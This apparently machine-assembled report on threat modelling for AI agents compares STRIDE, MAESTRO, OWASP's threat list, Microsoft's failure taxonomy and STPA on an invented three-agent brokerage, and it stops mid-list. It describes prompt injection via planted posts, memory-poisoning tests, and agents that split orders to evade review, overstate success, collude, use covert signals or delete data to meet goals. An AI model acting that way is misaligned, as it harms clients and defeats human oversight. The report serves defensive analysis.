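# Threat modelling for AI agents: writing scenarios of harm and checking them against real failures

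## Threat modelling and AI agents: the background

Threat modelling is a structured exercise in which a team works out, before any harm occurs, how a system could cause or suffer harm and what to do about it. The team's account of how that harm could come about is called a threat model. Engineers developed the exercise for ordinary software, and AI companies now use it too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, Meta runs threat modelling exercises to anticipate misuse of its models, and Anthropic includes threat modelling in one of its deployment standards. AI agents are harder to threat-model than ordinary software because of how they work.

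### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan steps towards a goal and acts through tools such as a browser, code or a trading account. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program that answers questions in a chatbot. By itself, it takes in text and returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that carries out actions based on the model's output and feeds the results back to the model.

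OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, lists planning, memory and tool use as an agent's typical elements. If someone asks an agent to book a meeting room, the model breaks the goal into steps and picks one, such as a web search. The surrounding software runs the search and returns the results as text. The model then uses the results to pick the next step, and this repeats until the room is booked or the attempt fails. Memory holds what has happened so far in the task and, in many agents, notes from earlier sessions.

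An agent's tools need permissions to have any effect in the world. These are the accounts, passwords and access keys under which the tools run. Permissions limit the damage a mistake can do, but they also create a weakness that security engineers call the confused deputy. An agent often has wider access than the person instructing it, and if it cannot tell an authorised request from an unauthorised one, that person can use it to do things they are not allowed to do themselves. In OWASP's example, an attacker who has no right to query a database tricks an agent that does into running a privileged query.

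*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) writes the loop as two equations. At step $t$ the agent's action is $a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t; \theta)$, where $o_t$ is what the agent has just observed, $m_t$ is the content of its memory, $\theta$ is the underlying model and $\pi$ is the rule that turns these into an action. Memory then updates to $m_{t+1} = \mu(m_t, o_t, a_t)$, where $\mu$ is the rule for what to keep. The update is important when looking for failures because anything the agent observes at one step can enter its memory and change its actions many steps later. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, describes this delay as a recurring property, in which hostile content can enter a system and take effect later in a different component.

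Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set four working criteria for the 30 products they documented rather than choose among existing definitions. A product had to work with little oversight, have write access to a computer, and cope with new and loosely specified tasks. It also had to pursue a broad goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. Write access matters most for threat modelling. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* uses a similar criterion, distinguishing agents from conversational assistants by their ability to change the state of other systems.

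### Why an agent can do harm that a chatbot cannot

Harm from a chatbot usually depends on a person acting on its output. If a chatbot writes malicious code for a user, the damage begins when the user runs it. An agent can run the code itself. Staufer and colleagues draw this contrast, using website hacking as their example of direct harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that an agent's failure may cause damage before anyone can intervene. The difference is one of degree, because conversation alone can hurt a vulnerable user, and a firm can require a human to approve an agent's riskier actions.

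Approval is a weaker barrier than it sounds, though. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) points out that an approval screen may show a harmless phrase such as "Update customer record" for an action that directly alters a live database. It also expects reviewers who face a stream of such requests to stop reading them. Both points come from an AI-assisted threat modelling exercise that an expert checked, so they describe plausible weaknesses rather than measured failure rates.

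Agents also read a lot of unvetted material, which exposes them to prompt injection, an attack that places text where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. An attacker might hide a line in a web page telling any visiting agent to forward its user's files. The attack works because the model receives both the user's request and the page's content as text, with no reliable marker to distinguish instructions from data. An agent with an email account can send the files, whereas a chatbot with no tools could at worst give a bad answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such attacks as particularly difficult to defend against because they arrive through content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

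According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots. A team that relies on safety tests of the chat version may therefore overestimate how safe the agent is. Published documentation will not make up for the missing tests. Staufer and colleagues looked for public safety information on the 30 products they studied and found none for 135 of 240 entries. Only four of the products came with safety evaluations specific to the agent. Anyone who deploys one of the other 26 has to do much of the analysis from scratch.

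Older methods of analysis need some adjustment for AI agents. Nguyen and colleagues say that most security frameworks carry over assumptions from traditional software: the program follows a fixed path, keeps no memory between runs and has clear boundaries, and hostile inputs look hostile. They argue that none of these assumptions holds once several agents share memory and pass tasks to one another. The first two already fail for many single agents, which choose their own steps and keep notes.

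### The four questions

Much modern threat modelling follows four questions. Adam Shostack, a security consultant, introduced them in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, according to a guide from Tufts University. In 2020 they became the core of the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement of principles by Shostack and fourteen other practitioners.

A team first asks "What are we working on?" and answers by describing the system. For an agent, the description covers its model, tools, memory and permissions, and everyone who can supply text that it reads. The Manifesto recommends more than one description because each may reveal different problems.

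"What can go wrong?" is the part most people think of as threat modelling. The team lists possible failures and attacks, using the description and what its members know of similar systems. The Manifesto recommends a diverse group at this stage and rejects the idea that the work depends on one gifted individual.

The team then asks, "What are we going to do about it?" It may remove a permission, add a check, run a test, or accept the risk. The Manifesto calls stopping before this step "Admiration for the Problem" and lists it among the habits that undermine threat modelling.

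The last question is "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, words it slightly differently, as whether "we" did a good job, and argues that the four questions give a business a common language for such matters. This last question is hard to answer. A team can check that it covered every part of its diagram, or that the engineers found the meetings useful, but neither check shows whether the failures that later happen were on its list of threats. To find that out, someone has to keep the list and compare it with events.

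The Manifesto advises asking the four questions early and repeating them often as the design changes. This advice matters even more for agents, because a supplier may replace the underlying model or a user may connect a new tool, leaving last month's description of the system out of date.

### Three traditions

People who use the phrase "threat model" for AI agents come from at least three fields: software security, safety engineering and writing on the risks of advanced AI. People in each field look for different things, and a list of threats usually shows which field its writers learned from.

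Threat modelling in software security starts with an imagined attacker. OWASP describes it as a repeatable process that examines a system "from an adversarial perspective". This makes the work concrete, because an attacker needs a way in, a method and something to gain, but it can also leave out harms that involve no attacker. Truong-Le and colleagues, who catalogued 284 distinct attacks on agents, excluded ordinary model errors, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and bias from their review. That boundary is sensible for a study of malicious attacks, but it would exclude an agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread a request, even though the folder's owner would be harmed just as much as by an attack. The Manifesto, which also came from the security field, warns against focusing too much on adversaries.

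Safety engineering developed around accidents, and it does not have to assume an attacker. One of its methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats a system as a set of controllers that keep processes within safe limits. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method for working engineers, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to advanced AI. An analyst names the losses to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them, then draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback they receive. Next, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, such as a command that is not given when it is needed, and then traces what could cause each one.

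The method can catch accidents in which nothing breaks. Thomas describes "component interaction accidents", which occur even when systems operate as designed. For example, a hospital might have one agent that reorders supplies when stock runs low and another that cancels orders that would exceed the monthly budget. The ward could run out of gloves even though both agents worked correctly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI in general: a loss may occur even when each system operates as it was trained to. A search for attackers or faulty parts would miss such accidents. The method requires a full model of who controls what, which is harder to draw for an agent that chooses its own steps than for a machine with a fixed program.

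In writing on the risks of advanced AI, "threat model" has a looser meaning. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers publish, defines it in the entry *Threat Models (AI)* as a story of how a particular risk plays out. The entry then quotes a stricter definition from *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a talk that DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah gave in a personal capacity. His definition combines "a development model that says how we get AGI" with a risk model that explains how the AGI then causes an existential catastrophe. Shah uses AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, loosely to mean any powerful AI system.

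Shah used the definition to show what was missing from familiar stories. In one, an AI single-mindedly maximises some quantity and therefore seeks power, resources and its own survival. This story has a risk model, which suggests remedies such as having the AI learn its goal from human behaviour, but it has no development model, so nobody can say how likely such a system is. Researchers could see how language models might grow into AGI, but they had no account of how this would lead to catastrophe, and so no remedy to aim for. Shah's own candidate was bad generalisation, in which a network trained on many tasks acquires general skills, the world changes (because of a pandemic, say), and the system still acts competently but no longer does what people want. Shah judged that the field still lacked compelling examples of either a risk model or a development model.

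Most teams that deploy agents are not worried about existential catastrophe, but Shah's requirement that both halves of a threat model concern the same system still applies to them. A scenario about an office agent has to describe a believable route to harm for an agent with the tools and permissions the office has actually given it.

The vocabularies of security and safety are starting to merge. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) treats the security term "vulnerability" as equivalent to the safety term "hazard", and avoids "accident" to leave room for deliberate misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines threat modelling to include both systems that someone exploits or misuses and systems that cause harm in other ways. This broad definition is useful for agents because they can fail with or without an attacker.

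### Hazard, scenario, incident and forecast

Anyone comparing what a team imagined with what happened needs to distinguish four terms. I'll illustrate most of them with an invented example in which a firm lets an agent read its inbox and pay its suppliers.

A hazard is a condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. In the example, the hazard is that the agent can send money to a bank account it has never paid before, without a second check. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives a stricter definition from STPA, in which a hazard is a state that will lead to a loss when combined with worst-case conditions around it.

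A threat scenario is one concrete chain of events in a threat model, from starting conditions to harm. For example, a fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions for the firm's AI agent to change a supplier's bank details. The agent changes them and pays the supplier's next genuine bill into the new account, and the firm finds out when the supplier complains. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly defines a threat scenario as a set of separate threat events with one or more sources, at least partly ordered in time. This order distinguishes a scenario from a list entry such as "invoice fraud".

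An incident is a recorded event in which harm, or a failure close to harm, occurred. If the firm loses £40,000 in this way and someone writes it down, that is an incident. Organisations disagree about near misses, such as when the bank blocks the payment at the last moment. *Name it to tame it*, which sets out definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, reserves "incident" for actual harm and would class the blocked payment as a hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. Two databases can therefore cover the same events but report different totals, and a scenario can look confirmed in one and untested in the other.

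A forecast is a claim about what will happen, preferably with a date and a number. OWASP cites one from the research firm Gartner that 33% of enterprise software applications will use agentic AI by 2028. For the firm in the example, a forecast might be a one-in-twenty chance of losing money to a forged invoice within a year. The invoice scenario describes one way that loss could happen, without estimating how often.

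For this reason a scenario can be useful for design without being a prediction. After considering the invoice story, the firm may decide to require a phone call before any change of bank details, and the rule may be worth having even if no fraudster ever tries. If one does try, the call may stop the fraud, and the firm will then never record the scenario as an incident. When people have acted on a scenario, the fact that it hasn't happened is weak evidence against it. Some AI-risk writing also has a practical purpose. *Threat Model Literature Review* judged the strengths and weaknesses of various stories by how well they helped researchers generate and choose projects, and cautioned readers not to take its verdicts as an overall assessment.

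People nevertheless rely on scenarios as predictions. A firm that spends its security budget on the top ten scenarios on its list assumes that its losses will come from those ten, and a regulator who accepts the list as proof of diligence makes much the same assumption. The rest of this report examines whether scenarios help people build safer systems of agents and how well they anticipate the failures that occur.

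## Describing the system and listing what can go wrong

A threat modelling team usually begins by drawing the system. For ordinary software, the drawing is often a data-flow diagram, which shows the programs, where they store data and how data moves. The team then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust.

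A drawing of an agent also has to show its model, tools, memory and permissions. For a multi-agent system, *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) adds a coordinator, which hands out subtasks, and a memory that the agents share. The team should also write down which identity each agent acts under. OWASP points out that agents often work through machine accounts and access keys, which may lack the oversight that comes with a person logging in and out.

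### An example: a small brokerage

An invented brokerage with 25 staff manages share portfolios for 2,000 clients. Each client has signed a mandate, a document that limits what the firm may buy for them. The firm runs three AI agents, all using the same supplier's language model.

The research agent reads news and social media posts about companies. It writes a short note on each share, with a score from −5 to +5, in the agents' common notebook. The trading agent uses the notes, live prices and clients' holdings to choose orders, and sends them to the stock exchange through a software connection called a gateway. The compliance agent checks each proposed order against the client's mandate, the firm's limits and the restricted list, which names shares the firm may not trade because its staff hold confidential information about the companies. It approves the order, rejects it or refers it to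 a person.

| Agent | What it reads | What it can change | Identity it acts under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | Newswire, company announcements, public posts | Notes and scores in the notebook | News subscription, notebook account |
| Trading agent | Notebook, prices, holdings, mandates | Live orders, its own entries in the notebook | Gateway key, notebook account, client-records account |
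| Compliance agent | Proposed orders with the trading agent's reasons, mandates, limits, restricted list | Its verdict on each order | Read-only account for client and compliance records |

Two people supervise the agents. The head of trading sets weekly targets and can stop the trading agent. A compliance officer reviews every order above £100,000 and every order that the compliance agent refers. The firm chose to give the compliance agent no memory between orders so that one bad order could not affect its review of the next.

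The trading agent is instructed to wait for approval before sending an order, but the gateway accepts any order that carries the right key. The approval check therefore works only if the trading agent follows its instructions.

The firm's main assets are its clients' money and shares, their personal data, the restricted list, the gateway key and the regulator's permission to trade. The notebook and the order log are also assets, because a false entry in the notebook can cause bad trades, and without an accurate log the firm could not explain those trades afterwards.

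Data or commands cross a trust boundary in six places:

- from public posts to the research agent, where anyone can write the text that the agent reads;
- from the research agent, through the notebook, to the trading agent;
- from the trading agent to the compliance agent, which receives the order and the reasons for it;
- from the trading agent to the exchange gateway;
- from the compliance agent to the officer's approval screen;
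- from the firm to the model supplier, whose computers process everything the agents read.

The boundary at the notebook is the easiest to miss because both agents belong to the firm. But a stranger's post can pass through the notebook and reach the trading agent as the firm's own research, with nothing to show where it came from.

Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system's boundary around the parts its designers have some control over. By that rule, the exchange, other investors and other firms' trading agents are outside the brokerage's system. The drawing still needs to show them, with arrows in both directions, because the brokerage's orders move prices and those prices affect its next orders.

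### Starting from the diagram

Once it has a drawing, the team needs a way to generate possible failures. STRIDE, which Microsoft developed for ordinary software, is a list of six kinds of threat whose initials form its name. The team goes through the diagram and asks how each kind could arise at each boundary. With six boundaries, the brokerage has 36 questions to answer, and some of the answers are:

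- Spoofing (pretending to be someone else): an outsider with a stolen gateway key sends orders as the trading agent.
- Tampering: an employee edits the notebook to raise a share's score.
- Repudiation (denying an action that no record proves): somebody raised a client's trading limit, and the log does not show who.
- Information disclosure: clients' mandates leave the firm in the text that goes to the model supplier.
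- Denial of service: a flood of posts keeps the research agent from reading company announcements.
- Elevation of privilege: the research agent, which should only write notes, gains access to the gateway.

These are all real concerns, and a team could produce them in an afternoon. STRIDE is less helpful with prompt injection. Suppose someone publishes a post with a hidden line telling any agent that reads it to score a certain share at +5. The writer used their own account and didn't break into anything, so the post doesn't look like spoofing or tampering. It fits best under elevation of privilege, because a stranger can now influence the firm's orders. A team that already knows about prompt injection can file it there, but the six categories wouldn't lead a team to think of it.

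Mistakes also don't fit naturally into any of the six categories. If the trading agent confuses two companies with similar names and buys the wrong stock, the client can lose money even though nobody attacked the system.

Ken Huang, a security consultant, designed MAESTRO to fill gaps of this kind (Huang, 2025, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*). It divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each. From the bottom up, the layers are the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with users and one another. A team using MAESTRO sorts its system into these layers and looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross layers. It then ranks the threats, plans its defences and keeps monitoring.

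At the brokerage, the data layer points the team to the notebook and the ways someone could poison it, and the framework layer points them to the outside code libraries on which the agents run. The evaluation layer prompts them to ask whether someone could tamper with the figures the firm uses to judge its agents, which STRIDE would probably not have done. The security layer is the most useful here, because Huang assumes that some agents will do security work and lists ways to evade, poison or take over such an agent. The brokerage's compliance agent is one of these, and a team that had drawn it as a safeguard might not have thought of it as a target.

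In a cross-layer threat, a compromise in one layer leads to a compromise in another. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure, uses that access to put false data in the agent's data store, and so corrupts the next version of the model. The brokerage doesn't train its own model, but a shorter chain would do it just as much harm. A compromised library could copy the gateway key, which the attacker would then use to trade.

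A small firm can do little about several of the threats in MAESTRO because they concern the inside of the foundation model, such as hidden triggers or attempts to find out what data went into its training. The brokerage cannot inspect the model, so it can only choose its supplier carefully. Huang also criticises older frameworks for ignoring collusion, and gives the example of several AIs manipulating prices in a market, but does not include collusion among the 13 threats listed for the ecosystem layer or among the cross-layer threats. A brokerage that worked only from these lists would miss the example most relevant to its business.

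### Starting from lists of known threats

OWASP's guide lists 17 threats to agents, numbered T1 to T17, and gives six yes-or-no questions for choosing among them. Each yes adds the threats linked to that question. The table applies all 17 to the brokerage.

| Question | Threat | What it could look like at the brokerage |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent work out its own steps? | T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | A planted post makes promoting one share part of the research agent's task |
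| | T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | Under a profit target, the trading agent splits a large order into parts below £100,000, and the officer never sees it |
| | T8 Repudiation and untraceability | The log holds the order but not the notes behind it |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 Memory poisoning | A false note about a company's debts affects orders for weeks |
| | T5 Cascading hallucination | The research agent invents a takeover bid, the trading agent repeats it, and the notebook now has two entries that agree |
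| Does it act through tools? | T2 Tool misuse | Planted text leads the trading agent to repeat one order a hundred times with its valid key |
| | T3 Privilege compromise | An attacker uses an old maintenance role to give the research agent access to client records |
| | T4 Resource overload | A flood of posts uses up the day's allowance of model calls |
| | T11 Unexpected code execution | Nothing at present, because no agent writes or runs code |
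| | T16 Abuse of inter-agent protocols | A forged message marks an order as already approved |
| | T17 Supply chain compromise | An update to the tool that fetches posts contains hidden instructions |
| Does the system rely on authentication? | T9 Identity spoofing | Someone with a copied gateway key trades as the agent |
| Does it need people to work? | T10 Overwhelming the human in the loop | Hundreds of referred orders arrive in an hour and the officer approves them unread |
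| | T15 Human manipulation | A misleading summary convinces the officer that a share has come off the restricted list |
| Does it rely on several agents? | T12 Agent communication poisoning | An attacker alters notes on their way to the trading agent |
| | T13 Rogue agents | A compromised research agent keeps writing plausible notes that favour one share |
| | T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems | An employee tells one agent that another has already checked a request |

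The brokerage answers "yes" to all six questions, so the questions don't rule out any threats. They work better when the team asks them about each agent separately. The compliance agent has no stored memory, for example, so T1 and T5 apply to it only through the trading agent's reasons. Even then, the team has to use its judgement, as OWASP does. OWASP's worked example of an agent that processes expense claims involves tools, memory, people and several agents, but OWASP discusses nine of the 17 threats.

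The list is a great help in identifying attacks. A team that had never heard of memory poisoning would know to look for it, and could borrow from the dozens of short scenarios in the guide. Some are close to the brokerage's business. In one, an agent obtains confidential information about a merger and trades on it illegally. In another, false exchange rates lead agents to negotiate currency deals at unrealistic prices.

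However, the 17 threats overlap a good deal. The brokerage could file a single planted post under T1, T6, T12 or T13, depending on which stage of the attack it was considering. A firm that reports it "covered 15 of 17 threats" may therefore have considered far fewer than 15 distinct problems.

Most threats on the list also involve an attacker, even where the harm could happen without one. OWASP defines T7 to cover agents that adopt harmful strategies "without direct malicious input", but an attacker causes the bad behaviour in its worked examples for the office assistant and the expense system. OWASP also presents cascading hallucination as a kind of attack, although a model can invent a takeover bid without an attacker.

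In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a list that covers accidents more fully. To compile it, Bryan, Severi and colleagues interviewed outside developers, consulted teams across Microsoft and tested existing systems. They then carried out a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. They sorted the resulting 27 failure modes into security failures and safety failures, which harm users or society and need no attacker. They also distinguished failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents make more serious.

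Using the safety half of the grid, the brokerage finds problems that it didn't find with any of the earlier methods. One is "harms of allocation", where an agent has to balance several people's interests without clear rules. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a scheduling agent that favours staff in the United States and gives colleagues elsewhere bad working hours. At the brokerage, if the trading agent can buy only half of the shares its clients want, it might always fill the largest accounts first. Small clients would then get worse prices, though nobody had decided that they should.

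Another failure is an agent that puts its objective ahead of everything else. In the whitepaper's example, an agent that has to add entries to a nearly full database deletes all the old ones. A trading agent told to keep every account's cash above a minimum might sell shares in the middle of a crash. The grid also includes organisational knowledge loss. After two years of automated trading, the brokerage may have nobody left who can run the desk by hand when the supplier's service goes down.

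Bryan and colleagues also built an email assistant that decided for itself what to store in memory, and sent it a message telling it to forward future correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. The attack worked on four of ten relevant emails and failed on the others because the assistant had not checked its memory before replying. When the researchers changed the assistant's instructions to encourage it to search its memory before every reply, the attack worked more than 80% of the time. The brokerage might well tell its trading agent to consult the notebook before every order, since that sounds like good practice, but this would also make an attack through a poisoned note more likely to work.

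A list of this sort goes out of date quickly. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven failure modes after a year of attacking deployed agents:

- compromised plugins, prompt templates and other supplied components;
- goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect it;
- an agent that gains permissions by claiming a false identity or role to another agent;
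- visual attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen;
- material placed early in a session that biases later steps;
- abuse of the standard protocols that connect models to tools;
- disclosure of an agent's tools, instructions or approval rules, which helps an attacker plan.

Microsoft says the original list had no meaningful precedent for the visual attacks. The brokerage can set these aside for now because its agents do not operate screens, but it would have to reconsider if the research agent began to read charts and screenshots. Microsoft calls the list "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist" and suggests asking whether each entry can occur in the system, under what conditions, and what control would detect or prevent it. Answering these questions takes longer than ticking boxes, but it makes the list specific to the brokerage.

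### Starting from the losses

STPA, the safety engineering method, works in the opposite order, starting with the losses the team wants to avoid. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts this first step to agents. The team lists everyone with a stake in the system, including people who never use it, writes down what each person values, and turns each value into a loss. The paper's example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books an appointment at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, which overlaps with a work meeting. While doing its intended job, and without any attack, the agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why, which reveals the appointment.

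The brokerage's stakeholders include its clients, its staff and the regulator, and also the strangers who trade on the same exchange. That last group makes a difference. A list of the firm's assets contains only things the firm wants to protect, whereas other investors could lose money because of the firm. The team might settle on these losses:

- L-1: clients lose money on risks they did not accept.
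- L-2: other investors lose money because of false prices.
- L-3: the firm loses its permission to trade.

Next come the hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten and leaving out component failures, which come later. They also advise against the word "unsafe", because a hazard is supposed to say what unsafe means. Two of the brokerage's hazards are:

- H-1: the firm's orders take a portfolio outside the client's mandate [L-1, L-3].
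- H-2: the firm's trading gives other investors a false impression of demand for a share [L-2, L-3].

A hazard can be restated as a constraint, such as "the firm's orders must keep every portfolio within its mandate". *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* derives constraints this way for advanced AI. One requires safeguards to match or exceed the capabilities of the deployed model at all times. The brokerage would breach it by giving the trading agent a stronger model while leaving the compliance agent on the old one.

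The team then draws the control structure. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* notes, so the head of trading and the trading agent both belong in the diagram. For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe. The table lists these for two of the brokerage's commands.

| How the command goes wrong | The trading agent sends an order | The compliance agent approves an order |
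|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | It does not sell a share that the client has just barred from the portfolio | It gives no verdict on a sale that would bring a portfolio back within its limits |
| Given when it causes a hazard | It sends an order that the compliance agent has rejected | It approves a purchase when the firm's earlier purchases already make up most of the day's trading in that share |
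| Too early, too late or out of order | It sends an order before the verdict arrives | It approves an order before the day's restricted list has loaded |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | It leaves a standing order open after the mandate ends | Its approval remains valid after the client's limits change |

Leveson and Thomas require five parts in each entry: the controller, the command, how the command goes wrong, the context, and the hazard that results. The context matters most. For example, approving a purchase is normally safe and becomes unsafe only because of what the firm has already bought that day.

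Finally, the analyst asks why each unsafe command might occur. The compliance agent could approve that purchase because it keeps no memory between orders, so it sees each small, legal order without knowing the day's total. This lack of memory was an advantage under OWASP's questions, because an attacker had nothing to poison, but in STPA it is missing feedback. Both analyses are right, so the brokerage needs a design that addresses both, perhaps one that gives the compliance agent a running total no other agent can edit.

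Leveson and Thomas also ask how a correct command could fail to take effect. With this question, the brokerage finds that its gateway can let an order through after the compliance agent has rejected it. A careful team could have found the same weakness using STRIDE, but STPA requires the team to ask the question.

The method is most useful for finding loops that cause harm even though every part works. Suppose the trading agent buys a thinly traded share because it has a good score. The price rises, people post about the rise, and the research agent reads the posts and raises the score, so the trading agent buys more. Each agent has done its job, but the firm's purchases alone have pushed up the price. The handbook describes a milder case on Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. The movement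 of the ferries triggered the devices, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

STPA has gaps too. It contains no catalogue of attacks, so an analyst who had never heard of prompt injection could fill in the whole table without thinking of it. The result also depends on the losses chosen at the start. If the brokerage had left other investors off its list of stakeholders, H-2 would probably be missing. The handbook reports that in every comparison with older hazard analyses, STPA found all the scenarios they found and many more. This is encouraging, but the claim comes from the method's creator, and the comparisons were with engineering techniques such as fault trees, not security methods such as STRIDE.

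STPA is attractive partly because its output can become rules that software enforces. Doshi and colleagues start with a loose requirement that the calendar agent notify people promptly, and make it exact by requiring that each change to an event be directly followed by one email to every attendee. They checked rules of this kind in Alloy, a language for modelling systems logically, whose analyser searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still do its work. The check covered only a simplified model, and they had yet to build the software that would enforce the rules on a running agent. They limit their proposal to agents with narrow tasks because it is hard to write exact requirements for an agent that may do anything.

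An equivalent rule for the brokerage would require the gateway to accept an order only if the compliance agent has approved that exact order within the last minute. This would close the gap whatever the trading agent did.

### Failures between agents

Many of the brokerage's hardest problems arise from interactions between its agents. OWASP has a separate guide for threat modelling multi-agent systems, which uses MAESTRO's layers. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) compared the guide with recent research and proposed 17 further classes of threat. They judged that the guide partly covered seven of these classes and did not cover the other ten.

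Several of the ten describe an agent failing to act as a check on another:

- Delegation pressure: an agent that plans the work forces a step through despite a checking agent's objections.
- Affective framing: an agent's confident or emotional wording sways the agent that checks it.
- Unsafe delegation escalation: a checking agent inherits permissions and begins to carry out tasks itself.
- Metric overfitting: agents learn to produce whatever scores well, such as outputs with certain keywords, without doing the task.
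- Evaluation failures: a vague or outdated test rewards wrong answers.

The brokerage is vulnerable to most of these. Its compliance agent reads the trading agent's reasons along with the order, so a well-written reason could get a bad order approved. If the firm showed the compliance agent only the order and the rules, those reasons could no longer affect its decision.

Two more classes concern context. An agent may mix up messages from agents with different roles, or a security filter may remove important information. If the brokerage installed a filter to strip suspicious text from posts, the filter might delete the sentence saying a takeover story was false but leave the story itself. The remaining three classes are a general breakdown of reasoning between a planning agent and the agents that carry out its plan, covert signals that agents develop to get past a filter, and attacks that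 split a task among several agents so that each part looks harmless.

The seven partly covered classes include goals that drift as agents pass a task along, false statements that spread from one agent to the next, and agents that overstate their success to one another. They also include hidden triggers in model weights that let copies of a model coordinate, agents that attack one another because their goals conflict, and the manipulation of people who maintain widely used software. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt call the remaining class "emergent collusion", by which they mean agents within one system approving each other's work to raise their joint score, rather than competitors keeping prices high. This could happen at the brokerage if the firm judged both the trading agent and the compliance agent by the number of completed orders.

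Some of these gaps are less serious than they look, because by its December 2025 version OWASP's main list described false information spreading between agents under T5 and mentioned inherited roles under T3. The paper also aims to anticipate what is possible, whether or not it has happened, and gives each class a one-line example with no estimate of how often it occurs. Its clearest addition is a set of failures in which every agent is legitimate and none has been hacked. OWASP's lists contain little about such failures, and STPA identifies similar problems with a different method.

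### Replacing the older methods or extending them

Some writers conclude from gaps like these that the older methods fail for agents. Huang argues that STRIDE and similar methods deal poorly with unpredictable behaviour, goals that go wrong, attacks on machine learning and interactions between agents. Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure the shortfall by scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems on a three-point scale. OWASP's work on agents scored highest overall, with 65.3% coverage. Across all 16 frameworks, the weakest areas were non-determinism (a mean score of 1.231), which means that an agent may act differently each time it faces the same situation, and data leakage (1.340).

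Nguyen and colleagues evaluated security frameworks for AI, so their figures cannot show that methods for ordinary software do worse. Their AI-assisted list of threats also focused on those that differ from the threats facing single AI models, which made low scores likely. The headline percentage is hard to interpret because they also report that no framework covers a majority of any single category. The study does show that someone who adopts a framework made for AI will still have gaps to fill.

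Others reply that the older methods need only extending, and most of the critics accept a version of this view. Huang calls STRIDE "a good starting point" that needs significant additions. OWASP writes that STRIDE and similar methods "must be expanded or mapped to AI vulnerabilities", and adds that elaborate new methodologies can put newcomers off. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) also write of extending classical security practice in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, their report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts. They want approval of a system to wait until teams have analysed how one agent's failure could set off others. They also warn that a system may have too many interacting parts for a human analyst to reason about, in which case threat modelling may itself need help from AI.

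The brokerage example supports extending existing methods, though it is invented and can only illustrate the point. Applying STRIDE revealed the stolen key and the missing log entry, and a team that knew about prompt injection could have used it to find the planted post. But adding categories to STRIDE would not easily have revealed the purchases that are harmless individually but harmful together, or the loop between the firm's orders and the posts it reads. Applying STPA revealed both, even though its handbook dates from 2018, before anyone was building agents on large language models, so where a method starts its analysis matters more than how old it is.

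A small firm can combine the five methods without repeating the whole analysis for each one. The brokerage could first agree on the losses it wants to prevent and draw its control structure, then check each boundary against STRIDE's six categories, and finally read the OWASP and Microsoft lists for anything it had missed. It helps to read the lists last because people who start with a list of 17 threats tend to stop once they have covered those 17.

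By the end, the brokerage has several dozen candidates, including the planted post, the order that goes through without approval, the large order split into small ones, the small clients who always come last and the loop that drives up a thinly traded share. Most are still a phrase or two long, with no account of who or what sets them off, what has to be true beforehand or how much anyone would lose.

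## Writing a scenario

"Memory poisoning" comes first on OWASP's list of threats, but the phrase alone gives the brokerage nothing to act on. It leaves open who would poison the memory, how, and what anyone would lose. A team turns such an entry into a scenario by answering seven questions:

- Who or what starts it?
- What has to be true beforehand?
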